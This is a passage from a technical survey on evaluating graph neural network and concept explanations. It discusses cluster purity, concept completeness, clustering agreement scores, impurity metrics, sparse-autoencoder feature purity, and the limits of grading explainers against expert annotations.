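Part of the rise on BAMultiShapes is automatic, because two clusters can't have a weighted purity above 0.5 when four labels are equally common, however good the explainer is. On the hospital network, purity peaked at four prototypes and then fell. The explainer trains again for each number of prototypes, so eight clusters need not be subdivisions of the four. The unweighted average may also have contributed to the fall, since any small mixed clusters would have pulled it down.

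Because fidelity barely changed on BAMultiShapes and the hospital network, staying within 0.02 on each, purity had a large influence on how many prototypes Azzolin and colleagues used. They chose the smallest number with satisfactory fidelity and purity, so they used six for BAMultiShapes even though eight gave purer clusters.

### Labels that make clusters look pure

The perfect purity on the mutagenicity data depends on a catch-all label. Azzolin and colleagues labelled each piece with the known motif it matched, or "Others" if it matched none. Suppose the cluster for everything except nitro groups contained four carbon rings, three chlorine atoms and three amine groups. Its purity would be 1.0 if all ten were labelled "Others", but 0.4 if carbon rings, chlorine atoms and amine groups each had their own label.

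Magister and colleagues used edit distance on a GNN trained on the same collection of molecules. Their concepts scored 6.97 on average, and the least pure scored 14.5. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Magister and colleagues used more clusters and scored neighbourhoods of nodes instead of local explanations. But edit distance has no catch-all label, so a cluster of unrelated structures can't get a perfect score.

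No expert or known rule could supply labels for the hospital network, so Azzolin and colleagues generated them from the types of people in each piece. A contact between a nurse and a patient, for example, became "NP". They kept the seven most frequent labels and used "Others" for the rest. They warn that this labelling may lower purity, because similar pieces with slightly different people get different labels. It could also raise purity, because a nurse who meets one patient and a nurse who meets eight both get "NP", although the graphs look quite different.

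A purity of 1.00 would not explain why fidelity on mutagenicity was only 0.81, even if the labels were perfect. Purity measures whether the members of a cluster match each other, while fidelity depends on whether the clusters contain enough information to predict the GNN's output. Adding prototypes didn't supply that information. Validation fidelity was 0.83 with two prototypes, 0.84 with six and 0.79 with eight. The local explanations may have left out what the GNN used for the molecules whose predictions weren't reproduced. On BAMultiShapes, two prototypes gave a low purity of 0.42 but a high fidelity of 0.93.

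### Purity in the brain-imaging study

Etemadyrad and colleagues used the same formula for purity and reported it beside the fidelity of their surrogate.

| Task | Purity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, structural | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Age, functional | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Autism | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The task with the highest fidelity has the lowest purity. Etemadyrad and colleagues conclude that the clusters are quite homogeneous, but they don't report how they labelled the local explanations. This matters because brain graphs have no simple motif, such as a nitro group, to serve as a label. If the labels were the classes, such as "autism" and "control", purity would measure how well the clusters separate the two groups of people, and the brain patterns within a cluster could still vary widely. With two nearly equal classes, even a single cluster of all the explanations would score about 0.5. If many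 explanations had a catch-all label, that single cluster could score much higher.

The number of clusters for autism is also uncertain, because the study reports two but the formulas use three concepts. The text describes purity as a mean and standard deviation across clusters, but the table gives only one number per task, so readers can't tell whether 0.85 is the purity of every cluster or the average of a perfect cluster and a poor one.

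### Concept completeness

Pure concepts can still be useless for explaining predictions, for example if they occur equally often in every class. Concept completeness measures whether the concepts are sufficient to predict the output. Yeh and colleagues proposed it in 2020. In Magister and colleagues' version, a decision tree receives only an input's concept and predicts its class. Completeness is the tree's accuracy on test data. (In research on clustering, "completeness" has another meaning: that all items with the same label are in one cluster.)

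On BA-Shapes, judging by purity alone would have favoured the less informative set of concepts. With two-step neighbourhoods, five concepts had a better purity (1.000) than ten (3.375), but their completeness was only 0.810, compared with 0.964 for ten. Five clusters were too few to separate all the roles that a node can have in the graph.

| Dataset | Completeness | Average edit distance | Range across concepts |
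|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 3.375 | 0–10 |
| BA-Community | 0.678 | 4.923 | 1–11 |
| BA-Grid | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0–0 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.949 | 1.167 | 0–4 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.965 | 3.100 | 0–8.5 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.713 | 6.968 | 0–14.5 |
| Reddit | 0.967 | 5.400 | 0–14 |

The Reddit concepts are nearly complete but far from pure. Similarly, another clustering algorithm reached a completeness of 1.000 on BA-Grid, yet Magister and colleagues judged from the drawings that its concepts were mixed. They could not confirm this with the edit distance because the subgraphs had too many nodes to score.

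Completeness scores also need a baseline. In BA-Shapes, 300 of the 700 nodes belong to the base graph, so a classifier that always predicts "base graph" is right about 43% of the time. One of the alternative clusterings had a completeness score of 0.431, which suggests its concepts carried no useful information about the classes.

Magister and colleagues trained and tested the tree on the true classes rather than the GNN's predictions. Their completeness score is therefore closer to accuracy than to fidelity. On the Reddit data, the score was 0.967 although the GNN was only 89.9% accurate, so the tree can't have been reproducing the GNN's mistakes. Testing whether the concepts are sufficient to explain the GNN would require a tree that predicts the GNN's outputs.

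### Scores that penalise unnecessary clusters

Teufel and Friederich's method found 14 concepts in a dataset with only two motifs, a house and a five-node cycle. Every concept contained only one of the two motifs, so label purity would be perfect even though many concepts duplicate one another. The adjusted Rand index and normalised mutual information, two standard scores for comparing a clustering with a set of labels, can detect this redundancy.

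The Rand index looks at every pair of items. The clustering and the labels agree on a pair if both put the two items together or both keep them apart. The adjusted version corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

adjusted Rand index = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected).

It is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random clusterings with the same cluster sizes.

Mutual information measures how much knowing an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label. If H(C) is the entropy (uncertainty) of the clusters, H(L) that of the labels and I(C, L) their mutual information, the usual normalised version is

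2 × I(C, L) / (H(C) + H(L)).

The score runs from 0 to 1. Unnecessary clusters increase H(C) and so lower the score, but unlike the adjusted Rand index, it is not corrected for chance.

The table applies both scores to the ten explanations from the earlier example.

| Clustering of 6 X, 2 Y and 2 Z | Weighted purity | Adjusted Rand index | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten together | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
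| Ten singletons | 1.00 | 0 | 0.58 |
| One X alone, the other nine together | 0.60 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| X split into two groups of three, Y, Z | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| X, Y, Z | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ten singletons score 0 on the adjusted Rand index but 0.58 on normalised mutual information, so normalised mutual information is a poor choice for comparing explainers with very different numbers of concepts. Adjusted mutual information subtracts the amount expected by chance and also gives the singletons 0.

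If Teufel and Friederich's 14 clusters were equally large and evenly divided between the two motifs, the adjusted Rand index would be about 0.14 and normalised mutual information about 0.42. These low scores may understate the quality of the clustering, because the clusters differed in how the motif was attached to the rest of the graph, and the GNN may have represented these cases differently. Magister and colleagues also found that a GNN separated houses by which side the connecting edge was on. When the labels are only "house" or "cycle", both scores penalise such distinctions, so they depend on the labels as much as purity does.

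### Purity of concept representations in vision models

Many networks learn concepts without clustering. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts human-named concepts, such as "yellow belly" in a photograph of a bird, and then uses them to predict the class. Each concept has its own learned representation, which may be one number or several. A concept's representation is pure if it contains no extra information about the other concepts.

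This definition has to allow for concepts that naturally occur together. If most birds with yellow bellies also have yellow wings, even a perfect representation of belly color will help predict wing color. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2023) proposes two scores that take this into account.

The oracle impurity score compares each concept's learned representation with the concept's true label. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the score as starting from a grid of AUROC values, one for each pair of representation and predicted concept. Suppose the true label for "yellow belly" predicts "yellow wings" with an AUROC of 0.80, but the learned representation of "yellow belly" predicts it with 0.95. The excess of 0.15 suggests impurity. The score combines these differences over the whole grid, and 0 is best.

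The niche impurity score detects information about a concept that is spread over several representations. A concept's niche is the set of representations most closely tied to it. The score measures how well each concept can be predicted from the representations outside its niche, averaged over concepts and niche sizes. A score of about 0.5 means the remaining representations predict no better than chance, while 1 means information about the concepts is widely dispersed.

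*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) questions whether these scores detect leakage, which is information in a concept's representation that doesn't belong to the concept. In the models it compares, the niche impurity score appeared to fall as leakage rose, when it should have risen too.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) raises a different problem, which is that a model might predict "yellow belly" correctly from the wings. Both impurity scores compare predictions with true labels, so they can't show which part of the image the model used. In tests on synthetic images, the two scores indicated no impurity even in models that relied heavily on the wrong regions. Changing those regions and checking whether the concept prediction changed did reveal this reliance.

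### Purity of neurons and features in language models

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated topics, so researchers also study features from sparse autoencoders. These networks learn to express a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model usually writes a short description of what each neuron or feature responds to.

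In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) define purity as the average precision of a feature's activations against its description. They select texts that activate the feature to different degrees, and an evaluating model rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept: 0 for not at all, 1 for partly and 2 for clearly. They discard the texts rated 1, rank the rest by activation and check whether the texts rated 2 come first. If there are three texts rated 2 and they rank 1st, 4th and 5th, the purity is (1 + 2/4 + 3/5)/3, or 0.70.

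Under this definition, purity depends on both the feature and its description. A neuron that responds to dogs and cars would have low purity with the description "dogs" but could have high purity with "dogs or cars". GLGExplainer's formula would penalise a cluster containing both topics if they had separate labels. Puri and colleagues accept unrelated topics if the description covers them all.

In one experiment, only the model that wrote the feature descriptions varied, and average purity ranged from 0.35 for the smallest model to 0.73 for GPT-4o. A low purity can therefore mean that a feature mixes several topics, that its description is poor, or both.

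They also compared neurons in the language model Gemma-2-2b with that model's sparse autoencoder features. Their clarity score measures whether texts written to match a description activate the feature. Their faithfulness score measures how much changing the feature's activation can increase the share of outputs that express the concept.

| What the descriptions refer to | Clarity | Purity | Faithfulness |
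|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Features, autoencoder with about 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Features, autoencoder with about 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The autoencoder features had higher purity than the neurons, as they are designed to, but lower clarity. Puri and colleagues explain that a description can be too imprecise for generating activating texts but close enough for recognising them. For example, one feature with low clarity and high purity responded to the phrase "under someone's belt" but had the description "belt".

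The neurons scored 0.61 on purity and 0.01 on faithfulness, which shows that a feature can match its description fairly well without measurably affecting how often the concept appears in the output. The faithfulness score may understate the neurons' influence, though, because it can't properly measure neurons that suppress a concept.

The ratings are another source of uncertainty. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini as the evaluating model. It agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0, but on only 79% of those that GPT-4o rated 2. *Circuit Insights* (2025), which uses the same framework, cites evidence that automated ratings correlate strongly with human assessments. Even so, the evaluating model replaces the expert who labels the members of a cluster, and its mistakes change the purity score even when the feature stays the same.

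## When the model and the expert rely on different evidence

If a GNN predicts mutagenicity from fused rings, a correct explanation of its prediction scores badly against an expert annotation that marks nitro groups. This is the main objection to grading explanation methods by expert agreement, and it applies to every error, ranking and overlap measure.

Better annotations don't remove the problem. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, points out that it isn't always clear whether a model used the annotated evidence. *Zorro* (2021), which presents an explanation method, describes the underlying dilemma that nobody can collect the true explanation of a trained model's prediction.

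### Four combinations of agreement and faithfulness

The table uses the 17-atom molecule again, with the nitro group as the expert's annotation. We assume that we know which atoms the GNN uses, which is unrealistic. Each explanation gives a 1 to the atoms it marks and a 0 to the rest.

| Atoms the GNN uses | Atoms the explanation marks | AUROC against the expert | AUROC against the GNN's evidence |
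|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | Nitro group | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fused rings | Fused rings | 0 | 1.0 |
| Fused rings | Nitro group | 1.0 | 0 |
| Nitro group | Three ring carbons | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Researchers usually have only the AUROC against the expert's annotations. A value of 1.0 could come from a faithful explanation of a GNN that uses the nitro group, or from an unfaithful explanation of a GNN that uses the rings. A low value could mean that the GNN uses a shortcut or that the explanation is poor.

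A larger test set doesn't solve this. Suppose the GNN relies on the nitro group in 60 of 100 such molecules and on the rings in the other 40. A method that always finds the evidence the GNN used gets an average AUROC of 0.6, while a program that marks every nitro group without running the GNN gets 1.0. More molecules of the same kind would make researchers more confident in this wrong ranking.

Explanations can look convincing even when the model has learned nothing useful. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits with random labels. The network did no better than guessing, but many explanation methods still produced sensible-looking maps, similar to those for a properly trained network. Only two of the methods fully passed both this check and a second one, in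 which the researchers randomised the network's weights. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that a network's structure can be enough to produce plausible maps on some tasks, so a failed check doesn't prove that a method generally ignores the model.

### Planted motifs that the network doesn't need

A network may not need a planted motif to predict the correct label, yet researchers still commonly test explainers on planted motifs. Tortorella (2025) describes the typical evaluation as starting from a benchmark dataset with annotated explanations.

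Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, examined how this happens. Despite the title, they didn't reject gold standards altogether. According to Chaszczewicz, they doubted removal tests more than gold standards, partly because removing one of two motifs leaves the prediction unchanged when either alone is enough to produce it. They recommended synthetic data with known answers, provided the design avoids several problems.

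One problem is that a network can have a default answer. If every graph contains either a five-node house or a five-node cycle, the network can answer "house" unless it detects a cycle. A faithful explanation of a "house" prediction then doesn't need to mark the house, because the network doesn't respond to houses.

Redundant evidence causes a milder version of the same problem. The house has six edges, three of which form its triangular roof. If no other part of the graph contains a triangle, the network can recognise the house by its roof alone. If it does, an explanation that marks only the roof is completely faithful, but its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

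Some gold standards are also easy to match without using the model. Personalised PageRank follows a random walk that keeps returning to the node being explained, and gives high scores to nearby edges. In many synthetic benchmarks that node is inside its motif, and most of the nearby edges belong to the motif too. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) compared twelve methods, and personalised PageRank did best on the standard synthetic benchmarks, although its scores don't depend on the GNN. On ten real datasets the best method was Saliency, which uses the GNN's gradients.

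Finally, the network may be a poor classifier, or its architecture may force it to process parts of the graph outside the motif. In either case, a low score can reflect the network rather than the explanation method.

Faber and colleagues built three benchmarks to avoid these problems. The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* calls them infection, community and saturation. An infection task, for example, can rule out redundancy. If a node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node, and only one path has that length, then every edge on the path matters because removing it would change the distance. No explanation method did well on all three benchmarks. Gradient-based methods had mixed results, and the two methods designed for graphs did poorly.

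Amara and colleagues report that only these synthetic benchmarks gave results consistent with those on real data. This is encouraging, but real graphs rarely have a gold standard, so the team's tests on real data relied on removal fidelity, which Faber and colleagues distrusted.

Careful design hasn't produced a stable ranking of explanation methods either. Chaszczewicz describes a data generator that Agarwal and colleagues built in 2023 to follow these recommendations. SubgraphX, a graph-specific method, did best on the generator's synthetic graphs, but gradient-based methods did best on three real datasets. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* also calls for checking synthetic benchmarks for shortcuts.

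### Accurate models that missed the rule

*Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (Sundar and Colwell, 2020) tested whether accurate models learn the right rule. Virtual screening uses software to pick out molecules likely to bind to a protein. The models receive each molecule as a fingerprint, here a list of 2,048 ones and zeros that record which fragments the molecule contains.

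The researchers created four datasets, each with its own planted rule. In one, a molecule was "active" only if it contained a benzene ring, an alkyne (two carbons joined by a triple bond) and a hydroxyl group (an oxygen bonded to a hydrogen). Each dataset had 600 active and 600 inactive molecules.

To explain a prediction, Sundar and Colwell searched for a set of fingerprint entries that alone would keep the model's score within 0.01 of the original. Each atom's importance score was the number of fragments in this set that contained it. They compared these scores with the planted rule by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers have the same pattern, regardless of their overall scale. If the rule marks the first two of four atoms and the scores are 2, 0, 2 and 0, the cosine similarity is 0.5. They normalised the result by the score of the same type of model trained on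 random labels.

Random forests, which combine many decision trees, and logistic regression both predicted activity very well, but their explanations matched the rule much less closely. Explanations from logistic regression tended to miss relevant atoms, while those from random forests tended to include irrelevant ones.

Sundar and Colwell checked whether the models or the explanations were at fault. They used the errors in the explanations to design molecules that the models should misclassify, and the models did misclassify them. This is stronger evidence than the low similarity scores because it tests the models' behaviour directly.

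Part of the failure comes from the data. The rule required benzene, but benzene was not among the 20 features most correlated with activity, presumably because many inactive molecules also contained it. Suppose only three of the 600 inactive molecules have an alkyne and a hydroxyl group but no benzene ring. A model that ignores benzene would then make three mistakes among 1,200 molecules.

Adding inactive molecules with two of the three fragments made such shortcuts produce more errors, and the models missed fewer relevant atoms, but they still relied on irrelevant ones. For example, ethers often occurred with benzene rings and alkynes in the source database, so they correlated with activity even though they weren't part of the rule.

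On real binding data, the models' explanations differed about as much as on the synthetic data. Sundar and Colwell conclude that when two accurate models have different explanations for a molecule, at least one must be wrong. This may be true of the chemistry, but each explanation could still accurately describe its own model.

These models were simpler than GNNs and had little data, so the results don't apply directly to newer systems. But they are relevant to Proszewska and colleagues' assumption that near-perfect predictions are a sign of the right chemistry. That assumption is safer for a rule about a single element, such as boron, than for a rule with three parts, where ignoring one part may reduce accuracy only slightly. One of Sundar and Colwell's rules was essentially the three-group task from Henderson and colleagues' experiments, so the 2020 results make it more plausible that the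 network caused the low AUROC on that task.

### Human explanations of language models

In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) asked a similar question about text. Their eight models received two passages and had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The examples came from a dataset whose annotators had tried to fool a model. Annotators who succeeded explained why the correct answer was right and why they thought the model had failed.

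In the simplest of three methods, a word counted as important if it appeared in the annotator's explanation and wasn't a very common word such as "the". The researchers correlated these marks with the absolute values of the Integrated Gradients scores. They then subtracted the correlation for an explanation written for a different, randomly chosen example. If the correlation is 0.30 with the right explanation and 0.10 with the other one, alignment is 0.20. Without the subtraction, a model could score well just because certain words always have high importance.

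| Model | Accuracy | Alignment with human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48.0% | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 49.2% | 0.18 |
| RoBERTa-base | 50.5% | 0.11 |
| ELECTRA-base | 52.3% | 0.17 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.4% | 0.04 |
| ELECTRA-large | 58.1% | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network | 40.0% | 0.12 |
| Bag of words | 35.8% | 0.01 |

BERT-base had the highest alignment by all three methods, but its alignment was still low, at 0.21. Higher accuracy did not mean higher alignment. The correlation between them was about 0.15 across all eight models and about −0.84 among the six transformers (the BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA models).

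The low scores are hard to interpret, though. Prasad and colleagues calculated them only for examples that the models got wrong, where it is less surprising for a model to have relied on the wrong words. The annotators were also explaining the mistakes of the model they had fooled, not the mistakes of these eight models. Integrated Gradients may not be faithful either, and another method could have given different scores, since Chaszczewicz cites a 2021 study by Neely and colleagues that found little correlation between a range of explanation methods. These figures also can't be applied to today's language models, which are far more capable.

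### Why comparison with experts is still useful

Low agreement can be a sign of a faulty model. If an explanation of a mutagenicity model highlights something that a chemist considers irrelevant, the chemist can suspect that the model relies on it and test this with specially designed molecules, like Sundar and Colwell's. The disagreement alone doesn't establish the fault, because the explanation may be wrong, but it suggests which inputs to try.

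Some users also care more about the phenomenon being modeled than about the model. In their framework, Amara and colleagues have users choose which of the two to explain. A chemist looking for the cause of toxicity wants to explain the phenomenon, while a developer debugging a classifier wants to explain the model, including its mistakes.

There is a good reason to prefer models that rely on accepted evidence, even if they are somewhat less accurate. Prasad and colleagues argue that people make better decisions with an AI system when they can anticipate how it behaves. A doctor who knows which symptoms a model uses can recognise a patient for whom those symptoms are misleading.

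Prasad and colleagues used expert agreement to evaluate models, comparing eight of them with the same explanation method. Most of the benchmarks discussed so far instead compare explanation methods on the same model. A low score can count against a model only if the explanation method is reasonably faithful to it, and can count against the method only if the model uses the annotated evidence. Without either assumption, we can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

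Accepted evidence can also be incomplete, in which case a model that had discovered something new would be penalised for it.

### Whether explanation supervision changes the model

Training a model's explanations to match expert annotations may change the explanations without making the model use the evidence the experts want it to use.

Suppose x is 1 when a molecule has fused rings and 0 when it doesn't, and part of the network computes

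1 − ReLU(1 − 2x).

With rings, the output is 1 and its gradient with respect to x is 0, because a small change in x has no effect. Removing the rings changes the output to 0, but a gradient-based explanation still marks them as irrelevant. If the annotation also marks them as irrelevant, explanation supervision won't correct the model's reliance on them.

In a self-explaining network, the explanation is part of the calculation: an extractor selects a subgraph, and a classifier uses it to make the prediction. Such networks can still give redundant explanations, according to earlier work cited by Azzolin (2026).

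One way to find out whether supervision changed a model is to test its predictions on unfamiliar data. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, did this with two synthetic and two molecular datasets. They divided each one into quarters by a property such as molecular weight, trained networks on one quarter and tested them on the other three. The guided networks had an extra penalty for large gradients on nodes that the gold standard marked as irrelevant. The researchers compared them with ordinary networks by

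(guided accuracy − ordinary accuracy) / ordinary accuracy × 100%.

Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. If it rises from 0.80 to 0.84, the score is 5%.

For graph attention networks, all 32 results in the main comparison were positive, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58% with an average of 3.8%. The networks received no annotations during testing, so this suggests that supervision can change how a network makes predictions. Zhang and colleagues also report that the guided networks scored well on faithfulness to the annotated nodes, but this is less informative about the effect of supervision because an unguided network might rely on the same nodes.

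The gains are probably smaller than they look, because each result is the highest of the values for three different quarters. If the values are −3%, −1% and 2%, for example, the reported result is 2%. Even if guidance had no effect, and each value were independently as likely to be positive as negative, about 28 of the 32 results would be positive.

Zhang and colleagues also filtered the molecular data so that only molecules in the positive class contained the annotated structure. This removed harmless molecules that shared the structure and would have made the annotation less reliable. Even so, guidance made GIN, one type of network, perform worse on two quarters of one molecular dataset. The researchers suggest that the annotations may have left out useful evidence or may conflict with how GIN combines information.

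### The Explanation Generalization Score

The same formula can grade explanation methods without expert annotations. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting score the Explanation Generalization Score (EGS). They find the connected subgraph that occurs most often in an explainer's results for a trained GNN. They then mark every occurrence in the positive training graphs and train a new GNN with a penalty on the remaining nodes. An explainer gets a high EGS if the new GNN does much better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary GNN.

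The full study trained 11,200 models, using four types of GNN and ten kinds of training on each of 280 combinations of dataset, quarter and training fold. One kind of training had no guidance, one was guided by the gold standard, and eight were guided by different explainers.

The gold standard led to the largest gains in the two comparisons that Zhang and colleagues highlight. On mutagenicity data divided into quarters by molecular weight, most explainers helped, but much less than the gold standard. Input×Gradient made the results worse for two of the quarters.

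On the synthetic graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero, mainly because of the procedure. The most common subgraph was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in such graphs. Every node then counted as important, so there was nothing to penalise and the new GNN was the same as an ordinary one. An explainer could therefore score zero even if its original importance scores contained useful information.

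EGS assumes that the true cause of a label predicts it equally well in every quarter, while misleading correlations change. It measures whether an explanation identifies that cause, which isn't the same as faithfulness to the model. If the original GNN relied on a shortcut, a faithful explainer would pass the shortcut on to the new GNN, which would probably do badly on unfamiliar data. EGS doesn't need annotations, but like expert agreement, it can penalise a faithful explanation of a flawed model.

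### Teaching a student network

Another approach measures how much an explanation helps someone learn. In a simulatability study, people try to predict a model's outputs, and some also receive explanations. Such studies are expensive, and their results vary with the participants' abilities. In *Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Teufel, Torresi and Friederich (2023) replaced the people with neural networks.

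Two identical student models start with the same parameters and train on the same graphs and labels. One also learns to reproduce the explanations. Neither receives explanations during the test, so the explanations can't reveal the answers. The researchers repeat this many times and take the median difference in performance. If the student trained with explanations does better by 0.10, 0.07 and 0.18 in three runs, the result is 0.10. A significance test then checks whether the difference could be due to chance.

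The main synthetic dataset had 5,000 graphs. Each contained a red-and-yellow star or a red-and-green ring, which determined its class, and a blue motif unrelated to the class. The students trained on only 100 graphs at a time, and the explanations marked the correct red motifs. The table gives the results over 25 runs. The AUROC columns show how well the students' own explanations matched the red motifs without and with explanation supervision.

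| Student | Median gain in accuracy | Node AUROC | Edge AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNES with a GCN | 0.02 | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.64 → 0.66 |
| GNES with a graph attention network | 0.01 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.55 |
| MEGAN | 0.12 | 0.64 → 0.94 | 0.66 → 0.96 |

Only MEGAN's gain was statistically significant. The GNES students barely learned the explanations, possibly because training a gradient requires a second derivative, which may have a weaker effect on the network's weights. MEGAN learned them almost perfectly and also made better predictions on new graphs, so supervision changed more than the explanations it displayed. This difference is a reason for caution about the brain-imaging results of Etemadyrad and colleagues, whose method extends GNES, although their data and annotations were very different.

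Explanations that marked the irrelevant blue motifs significantly reduced accuracy, while random noise only weakened the benefit of correct explanations. The task also had to be hard enough for the students to need help. A result of zero can therefore mean that the explanation is useless, that the student can't learn from it, or that the labels were already sufficient.

Teufel and colleagues describe this kind of usefulness as largely independent of faithfulness. This is because the student is learning the true labels. Suppose the model classifies graphs by their blue motifs. A faithful explanation marks those motifs, which will mislead the student. But the same explanation should help a student learning to predict the model's outputs, which is closer to the original idea of a simulatability study. The choice of labels therefore determines whether the test measures what a student learns about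 the task or about the model.

### Gold standards taken from the model

A direct test of faithfulness needs a gold standard that records what the model uses. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025) aim to provide one for edges in *A True-to-the-Model Benchmark for Edge-Level Attributions of GNN Explainers*.

Suppose someone sets the weights of a simple GNN by hand so that it counts the bonds between nitrogen and oxygen and outputs 1 if there are at least two. In the 17-atom molecule, the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds are the correct explanation because the network counts them, whatever a chemist thinks. Another hand-built network could output 1 only when it finds three fused rings. It would make the same prediction for this molecule, but the correct explanation would be the ring bonds. An explanation method that marked the nitro group for both networks would be wrong about the second, even though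 it would agree perfectly with the nitro annotation both times.

A test like this mainly assumes that success on simple networks carries over to trained ones, which may spread the same evidence over many weights. Even full knowledge of the network doesn't always determine the correct explanation. If the first network needed only one of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, someone would still have to decide whether the gold standard should mark one bond, mark both or give each half the credit.
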